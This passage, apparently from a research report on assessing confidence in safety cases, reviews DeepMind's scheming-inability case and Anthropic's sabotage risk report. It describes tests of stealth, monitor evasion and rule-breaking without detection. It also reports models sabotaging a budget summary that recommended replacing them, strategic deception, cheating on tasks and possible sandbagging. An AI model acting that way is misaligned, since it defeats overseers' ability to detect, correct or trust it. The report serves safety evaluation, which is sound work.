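Graydon and Holloway also tested whether the result depends on how the author divides the hazards. They merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which would make the method reject the argument. But the method's formula gives 0.555, so they seem to have divided by 21 when only three hazards were left. Merging the hazards still lowers the score considerably. However, the method compares the score with the remaining uncertainty, which is only 0.075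 here, so it would probably accept the merged version too. In that case, it would approve a system with a dangerous hazard either way.

In one method, an assessor fills in a questionnaire about the evidence, including whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard log. The correct answer is yes even if the information shows that they are incompetent, and that answer raises confidence in the log.

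Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods works in practice. The best evidence they found was an experiment and a survey. In the experiment, researchers used the same answers from 31 master's students both to tune a method and to test it. In the survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that another method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system without much stronger evidence. Researchers could gather such evidence by checking, for example, whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with low confidence scores go on to have more accidents.

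### Checking soundness before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples can't arise in Assurance 2.0, where assessors calculate probabilities only after they have judged the argument sound. No assessor would accept that a hazard list is complete with 0.1% confidence (which Bloomfield and Rushby misquote as 0.01%). The claim that depends on the list would then be unsupported, and the assessment would stop until the developer fixed the problem. For a list that assessors do accept, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the list. This gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%.

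The reply deals with counterexamples in which assessors know that a premise is very weak, but it is less convincing when premises only just pass the soundness check. Suppose assessors accept any premise they consider at least 90% likely to be true. Twenty premises at exactly 90% will all pass, and their average is 90%, but if they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 12%. Assessors check each premise separately, so the soundness check doesn't capture how small doubts add up, and neither does the average.

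Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the logical stage doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable premise from a strong one. They expect people to use the probabilities to find the weaker premises and investigate them. This is possible with the separate figures, but averaging them can hide a weak premise. If 19 premises are at 99% and one is at 90%, the average is 98.6%. A reviewer should therefore look at the lowest figures as well as the overall one, and calculate the product whenever the claim depends on every premise.

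Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss how splitting premises affects average confidence. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If a developer replaces the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived because arguments usually divide naturally into parts. They add that if a developer splits one test campaign into ten, each smaller campaign justifies less confidence than the whole.

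That is true of splitting evidence but not of splitting a claim. Someone who is 95% confident that a model gives no uplift for phishing must be at least 95% confident that it gives none for phishing by email, because the second claim is part of the first. An author can therefore raise the average by listing the safe parts of a problem in more detail. Splitting the weight along with the claim prevents this. If the stronger subclaim had half the weight, each of its ten parts should get a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway observe that whenever the authors they studied gave weights for a list of hazards, the weights were equal.

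Checking soundness first is still an improvement, because it prevents good evidence about one hazard from outweighing known bad evidence about another. But it makes the result depend heavily on the decision to accept or reject each premise. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their method with reasoning and worked examples, but have not yet tested it in the ways Graydon and Holloway asked for.

### Premises that several lines of argument share

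Developers often use two lines of argument so that one can support the claim if the other fails. This gives much less protection if both rely on the same premise.

Suppose a developer supports C2.1, the claim that a model gives no uplift for conventional attacks, with automated hacking tests and a trial in which novices attempt attacks with the model's help. Each line of evidence has a 95% chance of being good enough to support the claim. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − 0.05 × 0.05, or 99.75%.

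But both lines need the premise that the model did not withhold its ability. If the assessor is 90% confident in this premise, and the 95% figures apply only if it is true, confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9975, or 89.8%. Adding more lines that share the premise cannot raise confidence above 90%.

Doubt about the shared premise also lowers confidence in the claim much more than doubt about one line's own premises, because both lines fail if the shared premise is false. If confidence in one line's own premises drops from 95% to 50%, confidence in the claim falls only from 89.8% to 87.8%. If confidence in the shared premise drops from 90% to 50%, confidence in the claim falls to 49.9%.

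Authors usually draw a safety case as a tree with each piece of evidence on its own branch, which makes shared premises hard to see. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna became interested in this problem after a developer issued a safety case and someone then found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration (*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, 2025). This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, and those tests supported many parts of the argument.

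Their remedy is to label each piece of evidence with who produced and approved it, what equipment they used, and when it was submitted and approved. A program then searches for suspicious patterns and recalculates confidence in the top claim. They tried this on a train control system case with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program found that one reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report within three hours of its submission. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and treating all her approvals as doubtful cut confidence in the top claim by 68%.

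A quick approval gives the developer a reason to have someone check Green's reviews before the system goes into service, though it doesn't show that the reviews were bad. An AI developer could use the same kind of labels to show which tests shared a scoring program or a method of drawing out a model's abilities. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the list of things to record is potentially endless, since a fault could come from a supplier or from a supplier's own suppliers.

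To answer people who distrust the numbers in such calculations, they treat the confidence figures as rough starting points and look at the proportional change in the result rather than the result itself. That makes sense for finding weak spots, but it can't show whether the system is safe enough.

### Testing and proof together

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines how dependence between two arguments affects confidence in the claim that a safety program fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The first argument is that the program passed a long series of tests without a failure, and the second is that engineers formally verified it against its specification. The tests depend on the test oracle and the proof depends on the specification, so the arguments are dependent if a wrong specification tends to produce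 a wrong oracle.

In one example, each line alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. The second line reduces the doubt considerably, but not to the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

Whether the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together can matter more than how reliable either one is. In another example, the program passes 4,602 tests, and the assessor is 80% confident in the specification and 80% confident in the oracle. The doubt about the claim is 0.022% if the two are never wrong together, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if they are always wrong together. An assessor who records only the two 80% figures can't tell which case applies.

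Littlewood and Wright's most surprising result is that additional favorable evidence can lower confidence in a claim. In one example, the assessor begins with 80.0% confidence. A successful proof on its own would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure, on their own, would raise it to 99.96%. Adding the proof to those tests lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%.

In a more extreme case, an assessor's confidence drops from 99.6% to 66.8% solely because the program passes 17,921 tests in a row.

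A program may have a perfect test record because it is very reliable or because the oracle cannot recognise failures. In the extreme case, the chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47% after the tests. The assessor believes that a wrong oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and that a wrong specification usually goes with a worse program, so the perfect record lowers the assessor's confidence in the program.

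The successful proof has a similar effect. In Littlewood and Wright's model, every program passes verification against a wrong specification, while a program with faults almost never passes against a correct one. The assessor also thinks perfect programs are rare. A pass therefore raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% with the tests alone to 3.7% with the tests and the proof together.

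The same reasoning applies to a suspiciously good result in a cyber safety case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the scoring program is broken and records every attempt as a failure. Suppose also that if the program works, the model has a 5% chance of scoring 0 out of 40 tasks. A score of 0 then raises the chance that the program is broken from 1% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Testers can check whether the program is broken by including a few tasks so easy that any model should solve them.

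Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to these results. They searched for the examples by computer, and some of the numbers look unrealistic, such as near certainty that a specification is correct. Their assumptions about a wrong specification or oracle are deliberately pessimistic. They found no case where adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence.

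In their model, tests without failures can never count against the stronger claim that a program is perfect. A perfect program always passes, so

*P*(perfect | passes) = *P*(perfect)/*P*(passes),

and this can't be less than *P*(perfect). A developer who claims only that failures are rare doesn't have this guarantee.

### Allowing for a wrong argument

None of these calculations covers a flaw that nobody has thought of. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a correction. It points out that a risk assessment gives only the probability of a disaster assuming that its main argument is correct. This matters most when the calculated risk is very small and the possible harm very large, as when assessing whether particle physics experiments could cause a catastrophe.

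Their correction accounts for the risk if the argument is wrong. It has the same form as the bound at the start of the report, *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*, but *c* is now the chance that the argument is correct, *p* is the calculated risk, and *q* is the risk if the argument is wrong.

Suppose a developer calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument fails, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. This is about a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails, so lowering the claimed risk further would make almost no difference to the overall risk.

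Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own argument. They suppose a 90% chance that the argument is flawed and that people should take the original estimates at face value. In the example above, the risk would then be 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 11 in a million, which is about 11 times the developer's figure.

The chance that an argument is wrong is hard to estimate, but it is rarely negligible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says an argument can fail through mathematical mistakes, faulty data or uncertain assumptions. It also cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. An article can contain a statistical error and still reach the right conclusion, so this rate is only a rough guide. But it makes a one-in-a-million chance of error hard to believe for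 a long argument about a new technology.

The correction is large only when the argument is the main reason for thinking the activity safe, as it may be for a highly capable AI model with no record of use. Some critics object that reasoning this way would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. But if an argument that pencils are safe turned out to be wrong, people would still have excellent reasons to think that dropping one is harmless, so *q* is tiny and the second term adds almost nothing.

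Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same formula as a supplement to Assurance 2.0, citing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also warn about precise risk figures that leave out this kind of doubt. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

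For an AI developer, the hardest number to justify is the risk if the argument fails. If that risk is 10% rather than 1%, the overall risk in the example rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The developer can't take this number from the safety case, because it applies only when the case is wrong. The developer has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the record of similar models or the safeguards that would still work.

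## Review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

The cyber template is a sketch for an imagined model, but Google DeepMind has published a safety case about a real one. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They suppose for the sake of argument that the model is misaligned, meaning that it has such aims, and argue that it still could not do severe harm if Google used it internally.

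*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in all. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about its structure and weaknesses. Phuong and colleagues had already raised half of the 20 defeaters the reviewers list.

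### The argument

In outline, the case runs:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth is the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about one's own deployment. The argument has a separate line for each ability, with the premises that harm requires the ability and that the model lacks it. The argument is valid, and either line would be enough on its own.

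Phuong and colleagues considered how a misaligned model might do severe harm by sabotaging the company's code, research or decisions. They argue that this would take stealth, because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging a company, and a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They cite expert consensus to show that it would also take awareness.

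DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but the stealth line is partly a control argument, because it depends on how well people oversee the model. If Google relaxed its oversight, a model could do harm with less stealth, and the line would fail without any change in the model.

### The tests

Phuong and colleagues wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, Cover Your Tracks, the model must find a chance for subversion, take it and remove the traces. In another, Classifier Evasion, it must phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a further stealth test, Strategic Rule Breaking, in which the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by ignoring the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model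 scores best if it works out when it can break the rules without being caught.

Most of the awareness tests require the model to detect something about its own set-up. In Max Tokens, a configuration file limits how much the model can write at a time, and the task needs a longer answer. The model can succeed only by detecting the limit and editing the file.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion and failed most of the awareness tests. It was not harmless on every measure. In a test called Decision Sabotage, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Google later ran the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, with 50 attempts at each, and found it broadly similar to the 2.5 models. It solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. (Google's report mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in another.)

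Phuong and colleagues warned that their human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

### An undefined claim about an undefined system

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers could not tell exactly what this covers. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The diagram also doesn't mention scheming, although the paper's argument is almost entirely about it. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever its cause.

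"Internal deployment" is just as vague. It could mean use by researchers at Google DeepMind, or by any of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Google Cloud. The possible damage is much greater in the second case.

DeepMind also provided no description of the system as a whole. The reviewers drew up their own, with eleven components, including long-term memory, access to tools, safety monitors and the people who approve the model's work. They conclude that DeepMind tested only one component, the language model. This is a little harsh, since the awareness tests run the model as an agent that can edit files. But the tests don't reproduce the memory, permissions and monitors of a real Google workplace.

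The omission weakens both lines of the argument, because the deployed system could have abilities that the tested model lacks. An engineer who pastes internal security documents into a prompt gives the model knowledge it would otherwise have to discover. A program that lets the model carry out long sequences of actions can make up for a lack of stealth, because each action may look harmless on its own.

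Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not say what measurable result would invalidate it sooner. Google has commercial reasons to improve its models' planning and situational awareness, which make them more useful as agents.

The reviewers could not establish whether Google used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, but they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was only research, many of their criticisms describe what a later case would need to add rather than mistakes in this one. Some criticisms also concern format, such as evidence attached directly to claims and missing side-claims. In those, the reviewers are partly judging the case against a method that Bloomfield helped design.

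### How strongly the tests support the claims

The reviewers graded the evidence using the reasoning behind confirmation measures. They gave no numbers because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. The two people who did the grading found that it made them examine the evidence closely, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
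|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

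The safety case depends on a claim about what the model is able to do, but the evidence better supports claims about what it did in the tests.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on one problem, in which the model must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail these tests because it gives up too early or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers found that only Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion meaningfully support DeepMind's claim. They considered two others, Oversight Pattern and Decision Sabotage, weak evidence against it.

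### Accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind's diagram supports the stealth line of argument with the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. It cites "threat modelling and examples" for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion in the paper, and they offer two counterexamples.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, people had access to a powerful system and ordinary controls failed, so the damage did not require exceptional stealth.

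Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as severe harm by their definition. Both events were also accidents, and their relevance depends on how broadly one reads the top claim.

If the claim covers severe harm of any kind, the CrowdStrike outage weakens the case more than the reviewers say. A person can send out a faulty update by mistake without stealth or situational awareness, and so could a model. Severe harm would then require neither ability, so both lines of argument would fail together. The reviewers describe a similar scenario in which a coding agent changes a cloud service's settings, a human approves the change, and the service collapses under normal load, shutting down the payment processors, airlines and hospitals that depend on it.

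If the claim covers only scheming, an accident like CrowdStrike's refutes neither line. A saboteur has to hide a harmful intention and pick a flaw that colleagues will miss. Nobody at CrowdStrike had a harmful intention, and the flaw happened to get through among a great many updates.

Still, the accident weakens the support for the stealth premise. The file would have crashed the same computers if someone had written it on purpose, and people who miss an honest error may also miss a deliberate one that looks like it. A model that writes thousands of changes has many chances to get one through. In their counter-case on human oversight, the reviewers add that people get tired of alerts and come to trust automated work, and that many copies of one model can make the same error at once. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these differences between models and employees but had not resolved them.

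A third example, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is more relevant. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, built up enormous unauthorised positions and hid them with fictitious trades. The harm came from deliberate, covert rule-breaking that ordinary oversight failed to stop. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel's stealth was "top human-level", but he was a junior trader, and much depends on that term, which DeepMind never defined precisely. Kerviel also knew the bank's controls well, so his case doesn't count against the premise that harm requires situational awareness.

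### When one line of argument fails

Suppose an assessor starts with these figures, which are only illustrative:

| Line | Harm needs the ability | The model lacks the ability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Awareness | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Either line of argument is enough to support the conclusion. If the two are independent, confidence that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.37 × 0.36, or 87%. If the Kerviel example then convinces the assessor that harm does not need top human-level stealth, the stealth line no longer supports the conclusion, and confidence falls to 64%, which is the confidence in the awareness line alone.

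The false premise therefore lowers confidence by 23 percentage points. In an argument that needed all four premises, confidence would start at 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 40%, and fall to zero. An assessor who did not know how much the two lines overlap would have relied only on the stronger one, and their confidence would stay at 64%.

The reviewers object to this either/or structure, which guidance on the CAE notation discourages, and recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. They argue that a model with stealth alone could do harm if its prompt supplied the facts it needed, and that one with awareness alone could do so by persuading staff to relax their oversight. But these are objections to the premises that harm requires awareness and that it requires stealth, rather than to the either/or structure. If those premises were true, showing that the model lacks one of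 the abilities would be enough.

Showing that the model lacks both abilities would still help, because DeepMind could then rely on the weaker premise that every route to harm needs at least one of them. With the figures above, the chance that the model lacks both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, if the two are independent. An argument that relied only on this could give at most that much confidence, less than the original 87%. But it would still hold if some routes to harm needed only stealth and others only awareness, which would defeat both of the original lines. DeepMind has already run both sets of tests, so it could add this argument to the case without replacing anything.

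### When the tests mislead

Both lines of argument depend on the premise that the tests reveal what the model can do. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in this premise, and the 90% and 80% probabilities that the model lacks each ability apply only if it is true. Support for the conclusion is then 0.9 × 0.87, or 78%. If harm turned out not to need stealth, support would fall to 0.9 × 0.64, or 58%. If the tests turned out to be misleading, it would fall to zero, because neither line would have any evidence that the model lacks the relevant ability.

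The reviewers give several ways this premise could be false in their counter-case on the tests. The most serious is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. DeepMind lists it as a limitation, but the reviewers found no measures against it and no estimate of how much it would matter.

Sandbagging would do more damage than an ordinary testing error. If a scoring program were broken, nobody would know whether the model had stealth or situational awareness. But a model that fails on purpose has to recognise the test, so it has at least basic situational awareness, and the premise that it lacks awareness would be false, not merely unsupported. The model would also have some stealth, since it had deceived the testers, though perhaps not at top human level.

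The reviewers conclude that the case assumes the lack of ability it sets out to show. DeepMind could avoid this circularity with other evidence, for example by training the model to do well on similar tasks or by examining its written reasoning for signs that it was trying and getting stuck. Google found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible, so the second check is possible, although a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

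The reviewers go further and argue that tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot be enough on their own, because they cannot show the failure probability of about one in a billion typically required of systems capable of severe harm. That standard comes from established safety-critical industries and is not obviously suited to a few months of internal use. But DeepMind set no target of its own, so readers can't tell how much evidence would be enough.

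The remaining counter-case concerns DeepMind's reliance on evidence about the model alone. Test results for one version are weak evidence about the next if the developer keeps updating the model without strictly controlling the changes. A model that helps maintain the testing software could tamper with it. Managers under commercial pressure could weaken oversight, and incompetent staff could misread the results. A sound case would need premises that rule out these problems, and DeepMind's includes none that a reviewer could check.

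Because so many defeaters were unresolved, the reviewers did not estimate confidence in the top claim. They say their counter-cases show only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur. They noticed many of the problems on a first reading, and if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

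### DeepMind's later reports

DeepMind appears not to have answered the review in public, but Google has continued to use the inability argument. In 2025, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. Google calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and does not tie these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. But the inability argument was its stated reason for not worrying about a known tendency to deceive, so a false premise in the argument would seriously undermine that judgment.

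Google also had evidence from outside testers, who found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but unable to consistently complete complex, multi-step sabotage. This result supports the conclusion without relying on DeepMind's sixteen tests, although it too depends on the assumption that the model was trying its best.

The next model's results weakened the argument from awareness tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness tests, including Max Tokens, that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its stealth results were similar to those of Gemini 3 Pro. DeepMind still placed the model below the alert threshold because its results on the other awareness tests were inconsistent.

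In the illustrative figures, suppose this lowers confidence that the model lacks awareness from 80% to 50%. The awareness line then gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Combined confidence is still 78% if the stealth line is intact, but only 40% without it. By April 2026, when the reviewers attacked the necessity premise, it had therefore become more important than when DeepMind wrote the case.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, now uses stealth and situational awareness to define a "tracked" capability level, below the critical levels that require a safety case. When a model reaches the tracked level, Google carries out periodic risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside the company. The framework defines stealth as the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", a lower bar than top human-level stealth. But a model must have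 enough of both abilities to reach this level, so the framework still depends on the premise that harm requires both.

Google treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Google thus makes an inability argument for every such model as a matter of policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined an earlier version of the framework and found no quantified confidence level or safety margin for deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

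Besides testing whether its models can scheme, DeepMind has begun to test whether they tend to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the test tried to provoke them. Much of the misbehaviour came from role-playing and excessive eagerness to complete a task. In one scenario, a model was summarising a budget that recommended replacing it. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%.

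In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research software, where a misaligned model would have a chance to weaken its own safeguards. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to think about their situation. They seldom showed signs of recognising the tasks as tests.

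These results could support a third line of argument, that the model does not try to scheme. This argument would not depend on how much stealth or awareness a model needs to cause harm, so it could hold even if both existing lines failed. But like them, it would rely on the premise that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Google has started to give that premise more attention in other areas. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk assessment in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

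Two of the reviewers have since worked with others to see whether another company could build on DeepMind's case. Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They replaced the justification for oversight inherited from DeepMind with a new argument about overseeing the code. This raised questions of timing that DeepMind's case had not addressed, including how long the firm would take to respond after detecting a problem, and what it would do about code already in robots it had sold.

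## Deciding on the result and watching the premises after deployment

Suppose reviewers have found every step of a cyber safety case valid, settled every defeater and put confidence in the top claim at 95%. That figure is not enough for an executive to decide whether to release the model, because it leaves out how bad the harm would be if the claim is false and whether anyone could stop the harm in time.

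### How much confidence a decision needs

Ordinary decision theory offers a starting point. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a safe system, *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe one, and *c* the confidence that the system is safe. Releasing it is better on average than holding it back if *cB* is greater than (1 − *c*)*L*, which means

*c* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If the loss would be 19 times the benefit, the executive needs more than 95% confidence. If it would be 999 times the benefit, the executive needs more than 99.9%. If the company could detect the problem and withdraw the system after only a tenth of the damage, the loss in the first example would fall to 1.9 times the benefit, and about 66% confidence would be enough.

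Bloomfield and Rushby likewise advise decision-makers to ask how much harm could happen before anyone detects a bad decision, and whether they could recover from that harm. Some harms, such as a leaked secret, are permanent. Different decisions about the same model can therefore require different levels of confidence. For example, a company needs more confidence to publish a model's weights, which it can't take back, than to run a one-week trial with a hundred trusted users, which it can end.

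The formula also treats the company's gains and other people's losses as if they belonged to one person. Bloomfield and Rushby call the choice of a tolerable risk a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People seem to accept deaths from cars more readily than deaths from aircraft or trains. A developer can't work out an acceptable threshold from its own costs alone, and no standard yet sets one for frontier AI.

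Bloomfield and Rushby warn that when a failure could cause extreme harm, engineers can't reach the required one-in-a-billion failure rate by applying everyday methods more carefully. They say engineers have to design and justify the system differently from the start.

### Doubts that may remain

Few cases reach a decision with no doubts left. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts into four classes, according to whether the risk exceeds a threshold for concern:

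| Class | Risk | Can it remain in the final case? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold | No, the developer has to remove or reduce it |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in number and combined severity | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | Yes |

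Their example of a minor doubt is a warning from a code-analysis program that can't determine whether it has found a fault. People then have to review the warning, and they make mistakes. Ten such warnings might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

The same applies to incomplete records of hacking tests. If each incomplete record carries a 0.1% chance that a dangerous ability was missed, ten add at most 1% to the doubt about the top claim, while a hundred could add 10%. With a limit of 2%, ten incomplete records are manageable but a hundred are too many.

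The judgment that a doubt is small is itself a premise, and it may be false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the developer to consider the chance of having misjudged each doubt and the worst that could follow. The assessor can then leave doubts that pass this check out of the probability calculation or give each one a figure. Giving figures takes more work, but it keeps a long list of accepted doubts from being left out of the result.

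### Words and numbers

An assessor should withhold an overall figure while any defeater is unresolved, as the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did. The assessor also has good reason to withhold it when the inputs are guesses nobody can defend, since multiplying them only makes them look more exact.

Many practitioners would go further and avoid figures altogether. In the 19 interviews mentioned earlier, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*) found that practitioners preferred qualitative methods. They most often gained confidence through peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. The barriers to assessing confidence that they described included extra work, poor guidance and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. Diemert and colleagues recruited the practitioners through their own professional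 networks, so the results may not represent the whole field. The methods practitioners prefer also may not be the ones that lead to good decisions.

Vague words have misled decision-makers too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter on the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. An assessment gave the plan a "fair chance", people understood the phrase differently, and the confusion contributed to the failure. Even a rough numerical estimate would have exposed the disagreement. The Challenger managers, by contrast, trusted figures too much. A range of estimates and a list of the weakest premises would serve decision-makers best.

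Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting confidence to executives visually, since many have little technical background. A diagram could help them find the weak parts of a long argument, but if it marks a claim green, "green" needs a definition, just as "fair chance" did.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments about real models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Despite the paper's title, DeepMind had already published its case on scheming that May.

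Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report is written in prose and organised around four general claims and eight pathways to harm, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic expresses its conclusion in words, describing the risk as "very low but not negligible".

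METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. It had access to the unredacted text and put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict on each general claim:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agree |
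| 2. Its alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agree, with significant issues in the reasoning |

Claim 3 serves as a side-claim, because a clean test result is weak evidence if the model could have hidden its goals. Suppose there was a 5% chance before testing that the model had dangerous goals, and a model without them always passes. Claim 2 is true whether the tests would expose 90% of models with such goals or only 20%, but a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5% in the first case and only to about 4% in the second.

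METR doubted claim 3 mainly because Opus 4.6 could probably recognise artificial scenarios. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied largely on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR did not know how much pressure the employees had felt, and recommended tests that could set an upper limit on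 the model's abilities.

METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence against frequent or careless misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against a model that waits for a better opportunity. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could do this but considers it very unlikely.

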